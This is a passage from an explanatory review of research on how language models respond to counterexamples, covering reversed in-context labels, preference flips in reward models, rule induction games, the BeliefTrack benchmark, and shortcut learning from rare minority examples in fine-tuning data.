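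The paper also describes the measure as counting answers that are correct under the reversed labels, which would make sense. By that count, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.6 percent on film reviews. Ordinary accuracy is more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, accuracy on the usual labels of film reviews changed as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with normal labels in the prompt | Accuracy with reversed labels in the prompt |
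|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.7% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 91.9% | 37.4% |

With eight reversed examples, the model gave the reversed label more often than the usual one. The model is the same size as the smallest PaLM, and its result is a partial override by the 2023 standard. Accuracy fell roughly two thirds of the way to the 8 percent or so that a complete reversal would have produced. It was still falling fast between four and eight examples, so the result at eight is weak evidence that the model can't switch.

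The prompts also made the model less likely to adopt the reversed meanings in the examples, because each began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which implied the usual meanings. Instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which one would expect to give the instruction more weight, fell only to 47.4 percent on the same task.

The other models varied a lot. With eight reversed examples, the three Gemma models scored 66.9 percent (1 billion weights), 81.6 percent (4 billion) and 63.0 percent (12 billion) on film reviews, so the scores didn't consistently rise or fall with size.

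A low score with reversed labels should be compared with the score with normal labels before it is called an override. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, Llama-3.2-3B scored 34.8 percent with reversed examples but only 42.9 percent with normal ones, so most of the shortfall was not caused by the reversal.

Krishna Kumar's claim that the models became incoherent has more support on tasks with more than two labels. On the four-topic news task, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 43.9 percent of the time, the rotated label 20.8 percent, and an answer that matched neither about 35 percent. The reversed examples had weakened the old rule without replacing it with the new one. A two-label test can't detect this because every valid answer fits one rule or the other.

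### Reversed preferences

Researchers can also reverse the labels in preference data. A reward model is a network that scores possible answers, and developers use its scores to train a chat model to give answers that people like. A personalised reward model is meant to learn one user's taste, often from pairs of answers in its prompt, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the preference marks in prompts that each held four pairs from a simulated user. They kept only swaps that clearly implied the opposite preference on the test pair. Of the predictions that were correct before the swap, only 14.05 percent changed. The models were built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are very small by current standards.

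The models' accuracy suggests that their low flip rate mainly reflects a failure to learn to use the marks, rather than very strong priors. On new pairs, they chose the user's preferred answer only 51 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A model that ignores the user's history will still be right about half the time by chance, and those answers won't change when the history does.

Training accuracy supports the same conclusion. On a dataset with two types of user, adding the four pairs raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its training cases from 48 to 97 percent, but it scored only 53 percent on new cases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the text of the pairs. Telling the models to pay attention to the marks did not reliably help. It raised the flip rate from 6.83 to 8.98 percent on one dataset and cut it from 20.82 to 8.17 percent on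 another.

The team's alternative method writes the preferences into a small set of temporary weights before the model scores the new answers. Each preference pair pushes the weights towards features of the chosen answer and away from features of the rejected one. With this method, 77.81 percent of initially correct predictions flipped.

Part of that gain follows from the design. The team proves, for a simplified network, that reversing every pair exactly reverses the adjustment. Suppose the model initially scores answer A above answer B by 0.2, and the user's history adds 0.5 to the difference. Reversing the history subtracts 0.5 instead, so the difference goes from 0.7 to −0.3 and the model chooses B. If the initial difference were 0.6, the reversal would change the final difference from 1.1 to 0.1, and the model would still choose A. As in the belief-dynamics equation, the choice changes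 only when the evidence outweighs the starting preference. The new method also reached 61 to 75 percent accuracy on new pairs, so it did more than make the model's choices easy to reverse.

### Copying from the prompt against recall

A common explanation for partial reversals is that two processes inside the network compete. Each layer adds its output to a running set of numbers, which the last step converts into a score for every possible next word. One component can raise the score of "positive" while another raises the score of "negative", and the answer depends on the balance between them.

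Recall makes the usual label more likely, because pretraining has linked praise with the word "positive", while copying makes the label in the prompt more likely. Copying depends on attention heads, components that give each earlier token a weight and bring information forward from the tokens with the highest weights. The induction heads described in the previous section match identical words, but a new kettle review seldom repeats an old one, so a head must instead match the new review to earlier ones that also express praise and bring forward their labels.

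On this account, even a model that follows reversed labels relies on what it learned in pretraining, because it has to recognise praise before it can copy the label the prompt gives it. Better recognition would help a model copy reversed labels as well as recall the usual ones, which may partly explain why larger models switched more readily in the 2023 experiments.

Meaningless labels show fairly well whether a model is learning a rule from the prompt or relying on what the labels usually mean, because it has no stored association between praise and "foo". In experiments by Wei, Lu and colleagues, text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model, labelled film reviews "foo" or "bar" with 94 percent accuracy. With reversed labels and the same number of examples, its accuracy at following the prompt was 74 percentage points lower. The model could clearly learn a labelling rule from the prompt, but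 the usual meaning of the words stopped it from following the reversed one.

That comparison uses only the model's answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internals in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, though they studied models that take images as well as text. Given a picture of a peacock edited to have three legs, such a model often answers that the peacock has two. The team put up to 32 other pictures in the prompt, each with a question and the correct answer.

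The labels in this test are true and only the pictures are unusual, so it isn't a flipped-label test. The examples show that the answer should come from the picture, whatever the animal normally looks like, and don't teach that peacocks have three legs. With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL (235 billion weights) improved by 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

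Overriding the prior sometimes made a model worse on cases where the prior had been right. In the leg-counting task, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on edited animals but lost 7.0 on normal ones. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less overall, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures.

To find the cause, the team identified which parts of the image the network represented as "peacock" and which as "leg". After 16 examples, the network attended less to the "peacock" parts and more to the "leg" parts while producing its answer. This fits the competition account, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed the same shift with much less benefit, so shifting attention isn't enough by itself.

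A second experiment tested recall directly. With no examples in the prompt, the team blocked the parts of the image that pointed to the usual answer. Accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9 to 58.8 percent in Gemma-4 31B and by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL 32B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. The usual association was therefore causing some of the errors, and weakening it let the models answer from what the image showed. It is uncertain how well this carries over to text, where the contrary evidence is a set of labels to copy rather than a picture to inspect.

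Examples did not help reliably when the model lacked the underlying skill. Wang, Wu and colleagues also asked for counts of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no animal suggested a usual answer. The examples improved accuracy for some counts and reduced it for others. A model that fails to follow contrary examples may therefore have a strong prior, or it may be unable to do the task. Before counting how many reversed examples a model needs, researchers can run a trial with meaningless labels, which takes little effort and can help distinguish these two explanations.

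## Working out a rule from examples and correcting it

Even with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", a model can settle on a wrong rule after the first few examples and fail to correct it when later ones don't fit. The model formed this rule during the task, so a strong prior from pretraining isn't the only obstacle to revision.

Researchers study this with games in which a model sees some examples and has to work out the hidden rule behind them. They also use these games to test whether explicit reasoning helps. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out a long series of steps before they answer, which lets them check a rule against every example.

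### Games with hidden rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. Each game followed some normal rules, close to the usual ones, and some special rules the team had invented. The models saw only the transcripts and had to state the rules.

Suppose a chess piece moves one square sideways and two up, as a knight does. Later it moves four squares sideways and two up, which a knight can't do. Its special rule is to move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. A model that guessed "knight" has to drop that guess after seeing the second move.

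Some special rules in the other games work more like exceptions. In blackjack, a hand worth more than 21 normally loses, but under one special rule any hand with a prime total wins. A winning hand of 23 is then a counterexample to the normal rule. The model should add an exception for primes and keep the rule otherwise, because a hand of 24 still loses.

Most models stated the normal rules correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 percent on the special chess rule above, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25 percent. Reasoning models also did worse on special rules in the other three games.

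However, the team compared DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which has only 32 billion weights, so size could explain part of that gap. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule matched the true one, although it was one of the models under test. The team scored only the final rule, so the results don't show whether a model formed the wrong rule early and kept it or never had a good candidate.

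### How reasoning could make things worse

Jin and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of reasoning. At each step, the language model poses a sub-question, answers it, and moves its current belief part of the way towards the answer. The distance between the belief and the truth then changes as follows:

new error = (1 − s × r) × old error − s × noise

Here s is the size of the step, between 0 and 1, and r is the relevance of the sub-question, between −1 and 1. If s = 0.5, a perfectly relevant sub-question (r = 1) halves the old error, while a misleading one (r = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. The error added by a bad early sub-question can therefore carry through the rest of the reasoning.

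The team also claims to prove that error falls and then rises as reasoning steps accumulate, so that there is an ideal length of reasoning. The proof fails in their simplest case, where s and r stay constant. With s = 0.5, r = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error falls from 4 to 1.25, 0.56 and 0.39, then levels off at 0.33 without ever rising. Each step adds new noise but also shrinks the noise left from earlier steps. The equation therefore doesn't show that long reasoning must increase error, though it may well do so in practice.

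The transcripts are better evidence. Two annotators classified the failures of three reasoning models, and wrong answers to sub-questions made up roughly 80 to 95 percent of them, depending on the game and model. Needless arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers, was the most common error and accounted for 40 to 61 percent of failures. Some of the dice rules involve sums and primes, so the annotators must have had to judge when arithmetic was needless. Another 10 to 29 percent of failures came from generalising from a few examples without checking the rest, which is the error closest to ignoring counterexamples.

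The remedy changes only the prompt and the length limit. The prompt includes a template with instructions to list the relevant objects, propose rules and then check them against further cases. It also includes worked examples of solving sub-questions without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens keeps the model from going on too long. These changes raised accuracy on the first three special rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 percent. The reasoning models then beat the non-reasoning ones in most games. This suggests that the problem was how the models reasoned, and that an instruction to check helps.

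Reasoning models do better on a 2026 benchmark built on a different game. It adapts the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which a person learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both triples fit that rule, but they also fit "rising numbers". Trying 1, 2, 9 would distinguish the two rules because it fits only the second.

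*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses words and categories of meaning instead of numbers. Of the 12 models tested, the reasoning models generally did better than the instruction-tuned ones, but none came close to optimal play. Models that tried to disprove their own rules consistently beat those that looked for confirmation. Because the models choose their own test cases and can look for counterexamples, this study doesn't replicate the chess result. Reasoning may help more with choosing a good test than with reading a fixed transcript. We don't yet know whether newer reasoning models would still do badly on the chess transcripts.

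Models can also win such games without finding the rule. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), some models scored near zero at identifying the rule but still succeeded more often than people who understood it just as poorly. On one task, success depended on how far the model could copy an item from the examples, rather than on how much of the rule the examples revealed. A correct answer on a new case is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned or revised a rule, at least when there are few possible answers.

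### Wrong examples mixed with right ones

In the chess and blackjack games, every example was true. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced some examples with wrong ones, so the right response to a contrary case was usually to keep the rule. Each prompt contained ten examples and a warning that some might be wrong. The model had to write the rule as a short computer program, which the team ran on ten new inputs. The rule counted as correct only if all ten outputs were right.

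The table shows the percentage of rules that two models got right when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The list rules turn one list of numbers into another, for example by sorting it. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet.

| Wrong examples out of ten | GPT-4o, list rules | DeepSeek-V3, list rules | GPT-4o, Caesar cipher | DeepSeek-V3, Caesar cipher |
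|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9 | 43.1 | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 35.3 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 30.5 | 64.7 | 11.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both got steadily worse on list rules as the number of wrong examples grew. On the Caesar cipher, a single wrong example halved DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, while GPT-4o did slightly better with one or two wrong examples than with none. The wrong examples were random corruptions with nothing in common, so the "rule with exceptions" hypothesis from the kettle shop could not have explained them.

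A model's average accuracy can stay the same while the set of problems it solves changes a lot. DeepSeek-R1, tested on 100 instances of a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, solved 65 with clean examples and 65 when one example in ten was wrong. It solved 15 instances only with the clean examples and another 15 only with the wrong ones included, so the outcome matched in 70 cases, compared with about 55 expected if the two sets of results were unrelated. Some outcomes would probably change on a second run with clean examples too, so the wrong examples may not have caused all 30 changes.

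With one wrong example in ten, step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the Caesar cipher from 24.3 to 80.5 percent, but cut its accuracy on a cipher based on keyboard layout from 15.7 to 5.0 percent. Li and colleagues found that models often mistook the unfamiliar ciphers for Caesar shifts. Reasoning seems to help when it leads to a familiar rule that is right, but it can entrench a familiar rule that is wrong.

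In the arithmetic task, the true examples were sums in an unusual number base, and the wrong ones followed the familiar rules of decimal addition. In base 8, 27 + 15 = 44, but the wrong example gives 42. With reasoning, making one example in ten wrong lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 13 points in base 8 and 14 in base 9, compared with 4 on the Caesar cipher and 6.4 on list rules. Wrong examples may lower accuracy more when they agree with something the model already knows, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

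The team's own method uses software, rather than the model, to check rules. The model proposes several rules, each based on a random subset of the examples, plus one based on all of them. A subset may leave out the wrong example, which makes the true rule easier to find. The software runs every rule on all ten examples, keeps the one that gets the most right, and shows the model some of its errors. The model then proposes a revision, which the software accepts only if it gets more examples right. With one wrong example in ten, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on list rules to 57.2 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

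### Using a rule and stating it

A model may follow a rule that it can't state. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses an earlier experiment on people, in which the learner has to find out what makes an object "wudsy". The objects vary in size, colour and shape. The learner labels 25 sets of one to five objects and sees the correct labels after each set, so whenever the current rule gives a wrong label, the learner gets a counterexample.

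Thirty-four of the rules combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". On these rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7 percent of the last quarter of the objects correctly, and people labelled 93.2 percent correctly. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 93.4 percent when it also had to state its rule before labelling each set. On the 78 harder rules, such as "same shape as a yellow object", having to state the rule lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 73.7 to 68.7 percent, while people scored 79.2 percent.

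Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4's stated rules with those of a Bayesian learner, a program that builds candidate rules from logical operators and weighs them by prior probability and fit to the labels. By the last set, GPT-4 had stated a rule equivalent to the true one in 15 of the 34 simpler cases (44.1 percent), compared with 28 (82.4 percent) for the Bayesian learner. There is no figure for people, because the original experimenters found participants' descriptions too vague to use, so the gap doesn't show that people state rules better than GPT-4. The Bayesian learner also had operators such as "if and only if" built in, which let it express some of the rules very briefly.

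GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 percent of the time, so the stated rules were probably a fair guide to how it labelled. But those rules fitted only 90.1 percent of the labels it had already seen, which means about one label in ten in its prompt was a counterexample to its current rule, compared with one in 23 for the Bayesian learner. When the correct rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 ended with "small triangles or rectangles", which fitted 70 percent of the labels. It often built a rule by combining the features of earlier wudsy objects, and such a rule can fit many known cases but give wrong answers for new ones.

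### BeliefTrack and the set of surviving rules

When a model states a single rule, it is hard to tell how much of the evidence it took into account. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that measures this. In one of its two tasks, adapted from Wason's game, the model gets a list of candidate rules and a series of labelled triples. After every turn, it must name all the rules that still fit the evidence, and software works out the correct set.

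An invented example with four candidates shows how it works:

- **Rising:** each number is larger than the one before.
- **Sum:** the numbers add up to more than 10.
- **Product:** the numbers multiply to a positive number.
- **Range:** the largest and smallest numbers differ by at most 5.

| Turn | What the model receives | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 4, 1 does not fit | Rising, Range |
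| 2 | 2, 4, 6 fits | Rising, Range |
| 3 | Correction to turn 1: 9, 4, 1 does fit | Sum, Product |

At turn 1, Sum and Product both predict that 9, 4, 1 fits, so the label eliminates them. At turn 2, the two remaining rules, Rising and Range, correctly predict that 2, 4, 6 fits, so nothing should change. The correction at turn 3 eliminates Rising and Range and brings back Sum and Product, which fit both triples.

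The benchmark measures three failures. In a failed stay, the model gives the wrong set after redundant evidence, as in the second turn. In a failed update, it gives the wrong set after a correction. In a failed isolation, it gives the right set from the evidence alone but a wrong one when the user adds an irrelevant remark, such as saying they are certain the answer is Sum.

The update at turn 3 withdraws earlier evidence rather than adding a counterexample. A new triple, "1, 2, 9 does not fit", would have been a counterexample to Rising and left only Range. In a game with no wrong labels, one counterexample should be enough for a model to drop a rule. The failed-update score is weak evidence about how readily models do this, because it covers only corrections and so measures whether a model can restore rules it had eliminated.

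Xu and colleagues ran each test three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. A 47 percent failure rate therefore means that about 19 percent of individual runs failed if every test was equally hard, and more if some tests were much harder than others. A model that never found the right set also counts as failing to stay with it.

The team tested two small open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score was the number of rules shared by the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number of distinct rules in the two sets combined. At turn 3, "Sum, Product, Range" would earn 2/3 and "Sum" alone 1/2. The table gives the percentage of number-game tests that the models failed. In the second task, which the team used to check whether the training transfers, the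 model has to identify which faults in an electrical circuit could explain a series of readings.

| Model and training | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the number game | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on circuits | 42.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the number game | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
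| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |

None of the hidden rules in the test were hidden rules in training, and the training included no irrelevant remarks, so memorised answers don't fully explain the gains. The much smaller improvement after training on circuits suggests that part of what the models learned is a general way of rechecking candidates. However, the isolation figures for Qwen3.5-9B come from only 43 tests.

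Instructions worked less well, and a prompt that explained the whole procedure, including when to restore an eliminated rule, raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failed updates from 60 to 69 percent. Without the extra training, models also failed more often as the delay between the wrong evidence and its correction grew. The more redundant evidence the models received, the more often they abandoned a set that was still correct.

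One of the team's transcripts shows how explicit reasoning can cause this. The model had correctly narrowed the candidates to one rule, that the middle number is either the largest or the smallest. It then learned that 9, −3, −6 does not fit, as the rule predicts, since −3 lies between the other two numbers. But the model mistook this negative example for a counterexample. It reasoned that the triple "fails the rule" and eliminated the rule, leaving no candidates.

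Larger models also make errors on this task. In a pilot with 135 examples containing irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 46.7 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.2. The pilot did not test the stronger models OpenAI has released since then.

### Drift in long conversations

A model's answers can change gradually over a long exchange, as well as within a single turn in response to irrelevant remarks. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a debate, a persuasion attempt, a long reading task or a research task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety requests, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its stated answers and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 percent. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 had changed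 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions.

The team also gave models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 percent of cases. When one model tried to persuade another, stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

Persuasion can change a model's answer a great deal without presenting any case that its rule gets wrong, so these shifts differ from responses to counterexamples. A counterexample to "lying is always wrong" would be a particular lie that was clearly right, such as one that saved a life. A debater might offer one, but might equally appeal to sympathy or to what respected people think. With GPT-5, persuasion based on facts changed 72.7 percent of stated answers, and appeals to values, norms, empathy or prominent supporters changed 61 to 66 percent.

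A debate about a moral dilemma also has no known correct outcome, so a shift of 54.7 percent could be too large, too small or about right. In BeliefTrack, by contrast, software can work out exactly which rules should survive each turn. A new answer to the same question also doesn't show that a general rule has changed, since the model may just be agreeing with the other speaker. Testing whether the rule has changed would require new dilemmas that fall under the same principle.

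Geng and colleagues checked whether specific information caused the shifts after reading. In a small test on ten political topics, they blanked out the sentences most closely related to each topic. Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers after reading the conservative texts, both in full and with 200 sentences removed. For DeepSeek-V3.1, removing the sentences reduced the figure from 16.7 to 6.7 percent. At least for Grok 4, the general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than any particular fact or case in it.

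## How many counterexamples in training data change the rule learned

Fine-tuning data, unlike a prompt, can contain a handful of counterexamples among hundreds of thousands of ordinary cases. Most experiments of this kind train the model on both from the start, so they measure which of two rules it learns, which is not quite the same as how it stops using a rule it has already learned.

### Why models learn rare counterexamples late

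Suppose the kettle shop fine-tunes its model on 1,000 favourable reviews, 998 labelled "positive" and two labelled "negative". Training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the labels. For two labels, developers usually use the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Under this loss, each example pushes the log-odds towards its own label by one minus the probability the model gave that label. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, each "positive" review pushes the log-odds of "positive" up by 0.01 and each "negative" review pushes them down by 0.99.

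| Probability of "positive" | Total push up from 998 reviews | Total push down from 2 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 499 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 99.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.998 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If 998 of a thousand favourable reviews are labelled "positive" and 2 are contrary, the ordinary reviews initially outweigh the contrary ones by 499 to 1. The contrary reviews begin to matter only once the model has fitted nearly all the others. The two groups' effects on the model cancel out when it gives "positive" a probability of 0.998, the share of reviews with that label. A model that can tell only that a review is favourable will stop there and keep its rule. With 100 contrary reviews in the thousand, it would stop at 0.9, and its answer would change only if more than half were contrary. The belief-dynamics equation gave the same result for mixed prompts.

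The outcome changes if some other feature tells the contrary cases apart. Suppose both contrary reviews are for kettles and none of the other 998 are. The model can then adjust a weight that affects only kettle reviews. The 998 don't push on that weight at all, so two reviews are eventually enough to make the model answer "negative" for kettles. It takes a while, though. In a toy model with one weight for praise and one for kettles, both starting at zero and changing in small steps, the kettle reviews take more than thirty times as long to cross 0.5 as the other reviews take to reach 0.99. (Practical training methods rescale the steps, so the real ratio will differ.)

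If ten of the 998 ordinary reviews had also been for kettles, the pushes on the kettle weight would balance at a predicted probability of 10/12, or 0.83, and the model would still apply the rule to kettles. Whether the model keeps the rule therefore depends on the share of counterexamples among the cases it can tell apart from the rest, which may be very different from their share in the whole dataset.

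The same arithmetic makes shortcuts hard to remove. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in most training cases but not in general. Once the model has fitted those cases with the shortcut, further training on them does little to teach it the true rule, even though that rule would fit them as well. Nearly all the pressure to learn the true rule then comes from minority examples, the few training cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an earlier study of such a situation, in which a model trained with cross-entropy (the logistic loss extended to any number of labels) learned only some of the relevant predictive features.

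### What 727 sentence pairs can do

The best-known shortcut in language data is word overlap. MNLI labels about 393,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the second sentence only repeats words from the first, it usually follows. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager". But "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists". The second example is from HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built in 2019 to catch models that rely on overlap. Such models score about 50 percent on it.

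In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 minority examples in MNLI, or 0.19 percent of the data. In these pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. They then fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early Google model, and RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on ten times as much text. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

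| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

All five models trained on the same 727 pairs, but these didn't help the one without pretraining on HANS. To test whether pretraining alone had taught the others to ignore overlap, the team took the training pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removed those with the most word overlap first. After they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data this way, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. So the models needed counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining made them better at learning from those.

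However, 6.4 percent of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably contributed to the effect.

The correction was also uneven. HANS contains three kinds of overlap, and 85 percent of the 727 pairs belong to the kind where the second sentence reuses words from anywhere in the first. BERT-base scored 75.8 percent on that kind but 52.7 percent on pairs like the one about the tourists, where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. The kinds may differ in difficulty, but the model seems to have corrected its rule mainly where it had counterexamples.

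The models also learned the minority examples late, as expected from the arithmetic. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after three to five epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on unseen pairs that contradict the shortcut rose until about the tenth. Its loss on such pairs in the training set took more than 15 epochs to get near zero. A model will therefore tend to keep the shortcut if training stops when ordinary accuracy levels off. An earlier published BERT-base had almost the same MNLI accuracy (84.0 percent) but scored only 53.8 percent on HANS, and Tu and colleagues attribute their better result to longer fine-tuning.

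### Why 247 examples helped less on another task

The results were much worse on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of 364,000 pairs in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut here is to assume that questions with the same words have the same meaning. Tu and colleagues found 247 minority examples. They tested the models on PAWS, whose pairs include "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. BERT-base scored 36.1 percent, less than the 40.6 percent it scored without pretraining, and the best model scored 42.6 percent.

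The kind of minority example seems to matter more than the number. Models trained directly on 11,990 examples from the HANS test set all quickly reached 100 percent accuracy. With the same number of examples from the PAWS test set, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach about 90 percent even with all the examples. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, whereas PAWS questions average 20.7 words and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred examples may therefore be plenty for learning the HANS pattern but far too few for PAWS.

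The few minority examples in QQP still had a measurable effect. Training BERT-base on several related datasets at once raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1 to 45.9 percent. Repeating the training without 228 of QQP's minority examples lowered accuracy to 38.2 percent, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3 percent. Most of the gain therefore depended on 0.06 percent of the dataset. This is better evidence than the MNLI test that a few counterexamples can have a large effect, because this test removed nothing else.

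### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

Nobody controls how many examples support each rule in a natural dataset. To control this exactly, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) generated their own sentences for *Learning Which Features Matter*. Each of their 20 tasks paired a linguistic rule with a surface rule that gave the same labels. For example, every sentence with label 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while sentences with label 0 had neither. The researchers then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences with ones that fitted the linguistic rule but contradicted the surface rule. In a training set of 10,000, that is 10, 30 or 100 sentences.

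To find out which rule a model had learned, the team tested it on sentences where the two rules disagreed. They compared RoBERTa models with different amounts of pretraining:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
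| About 30 billion | Already partway there at 0% |

Pretraining had this effect mainly by changing which rule the models preferred. Differences in their ability to detect the linguistic features mattered less. When only one rule fitted the labels, most models learned it almost perfectly, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. In the belief-dynamics equation, more pretraining raised the prior of the linguistic rule, so the models needed less evidence to reach the transition point.

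The shares in the table pool many tasks, and results varied a lot between tasks. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred rules about capital letters. In one task, the surface rule was whether the sentence was in title case, and the linguistic rule was whether it had an irregular past-tense verb. To learn the linguistic rule, the most heavily pretrained model needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller pretraining sets, so network size may explain part of the trend.

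### Some features are harder to extract

A model will presumably need more counterexamples if the true rule depends on a feature the model can barely detect. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the number needed from how easily a model can extract each feature.

They measured how easy each feature is to extract by its minimum description length, the number of bits required to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations of the sentences. To estimate this, they trained a classifier to detect the feature on increasing amounts of data. If the classifier becomes accurate with little data, few bits are needed and the feature counts as easy to extract. They then divided the shortcut's description length by the true feature's, so a higher ratio means the true feature is easier to extract relative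 to the shortcut.

In the first test, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the true rule was whether it contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, counterexamples making up 0.1 percent of the data removed all the errors. When the true rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect (a ratio of about 0.001), the network failed even when a large share of its training data contradicted the shortcut.

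The team then fine-tuned language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, in 20 tasks with about 2,000 training examples each. In one type of task, the true rule was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the sentence began with certain words, such as "often". For each task, they tested seven shares of counterexamples, from 0 to 50 percent, and found the lowest that produced nearly perfect performance. Tasks with a higher ratio tended to need a lower share, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another Google model. For some tasks with a high ratio, the models learned the true rule without any counterexamples.

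Lovering and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. Their measurement was also close to the outcome it was meant to predict. For the language tasks, they measured how extractable the true feature was by training a classifier to separate counterexamples from ordinary cases with the shortcut, which the fine-tuned model also has to learn to do. This makes a strong correlation less surprising, although a more independent measurement gave similar values on the artificial sequences.

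A model that stops using a shortcut may still represent it internally. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that some shortcut features remained easy to extract from small networks trained on artificial data, even when the data was balanced so that those features no longer predicted the label. The paper puts word overlap in this group, which makes sense because overlap helps a model judge whether one sentence follows from another if it also considers word order and grammar.

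### What carries over to large generative models

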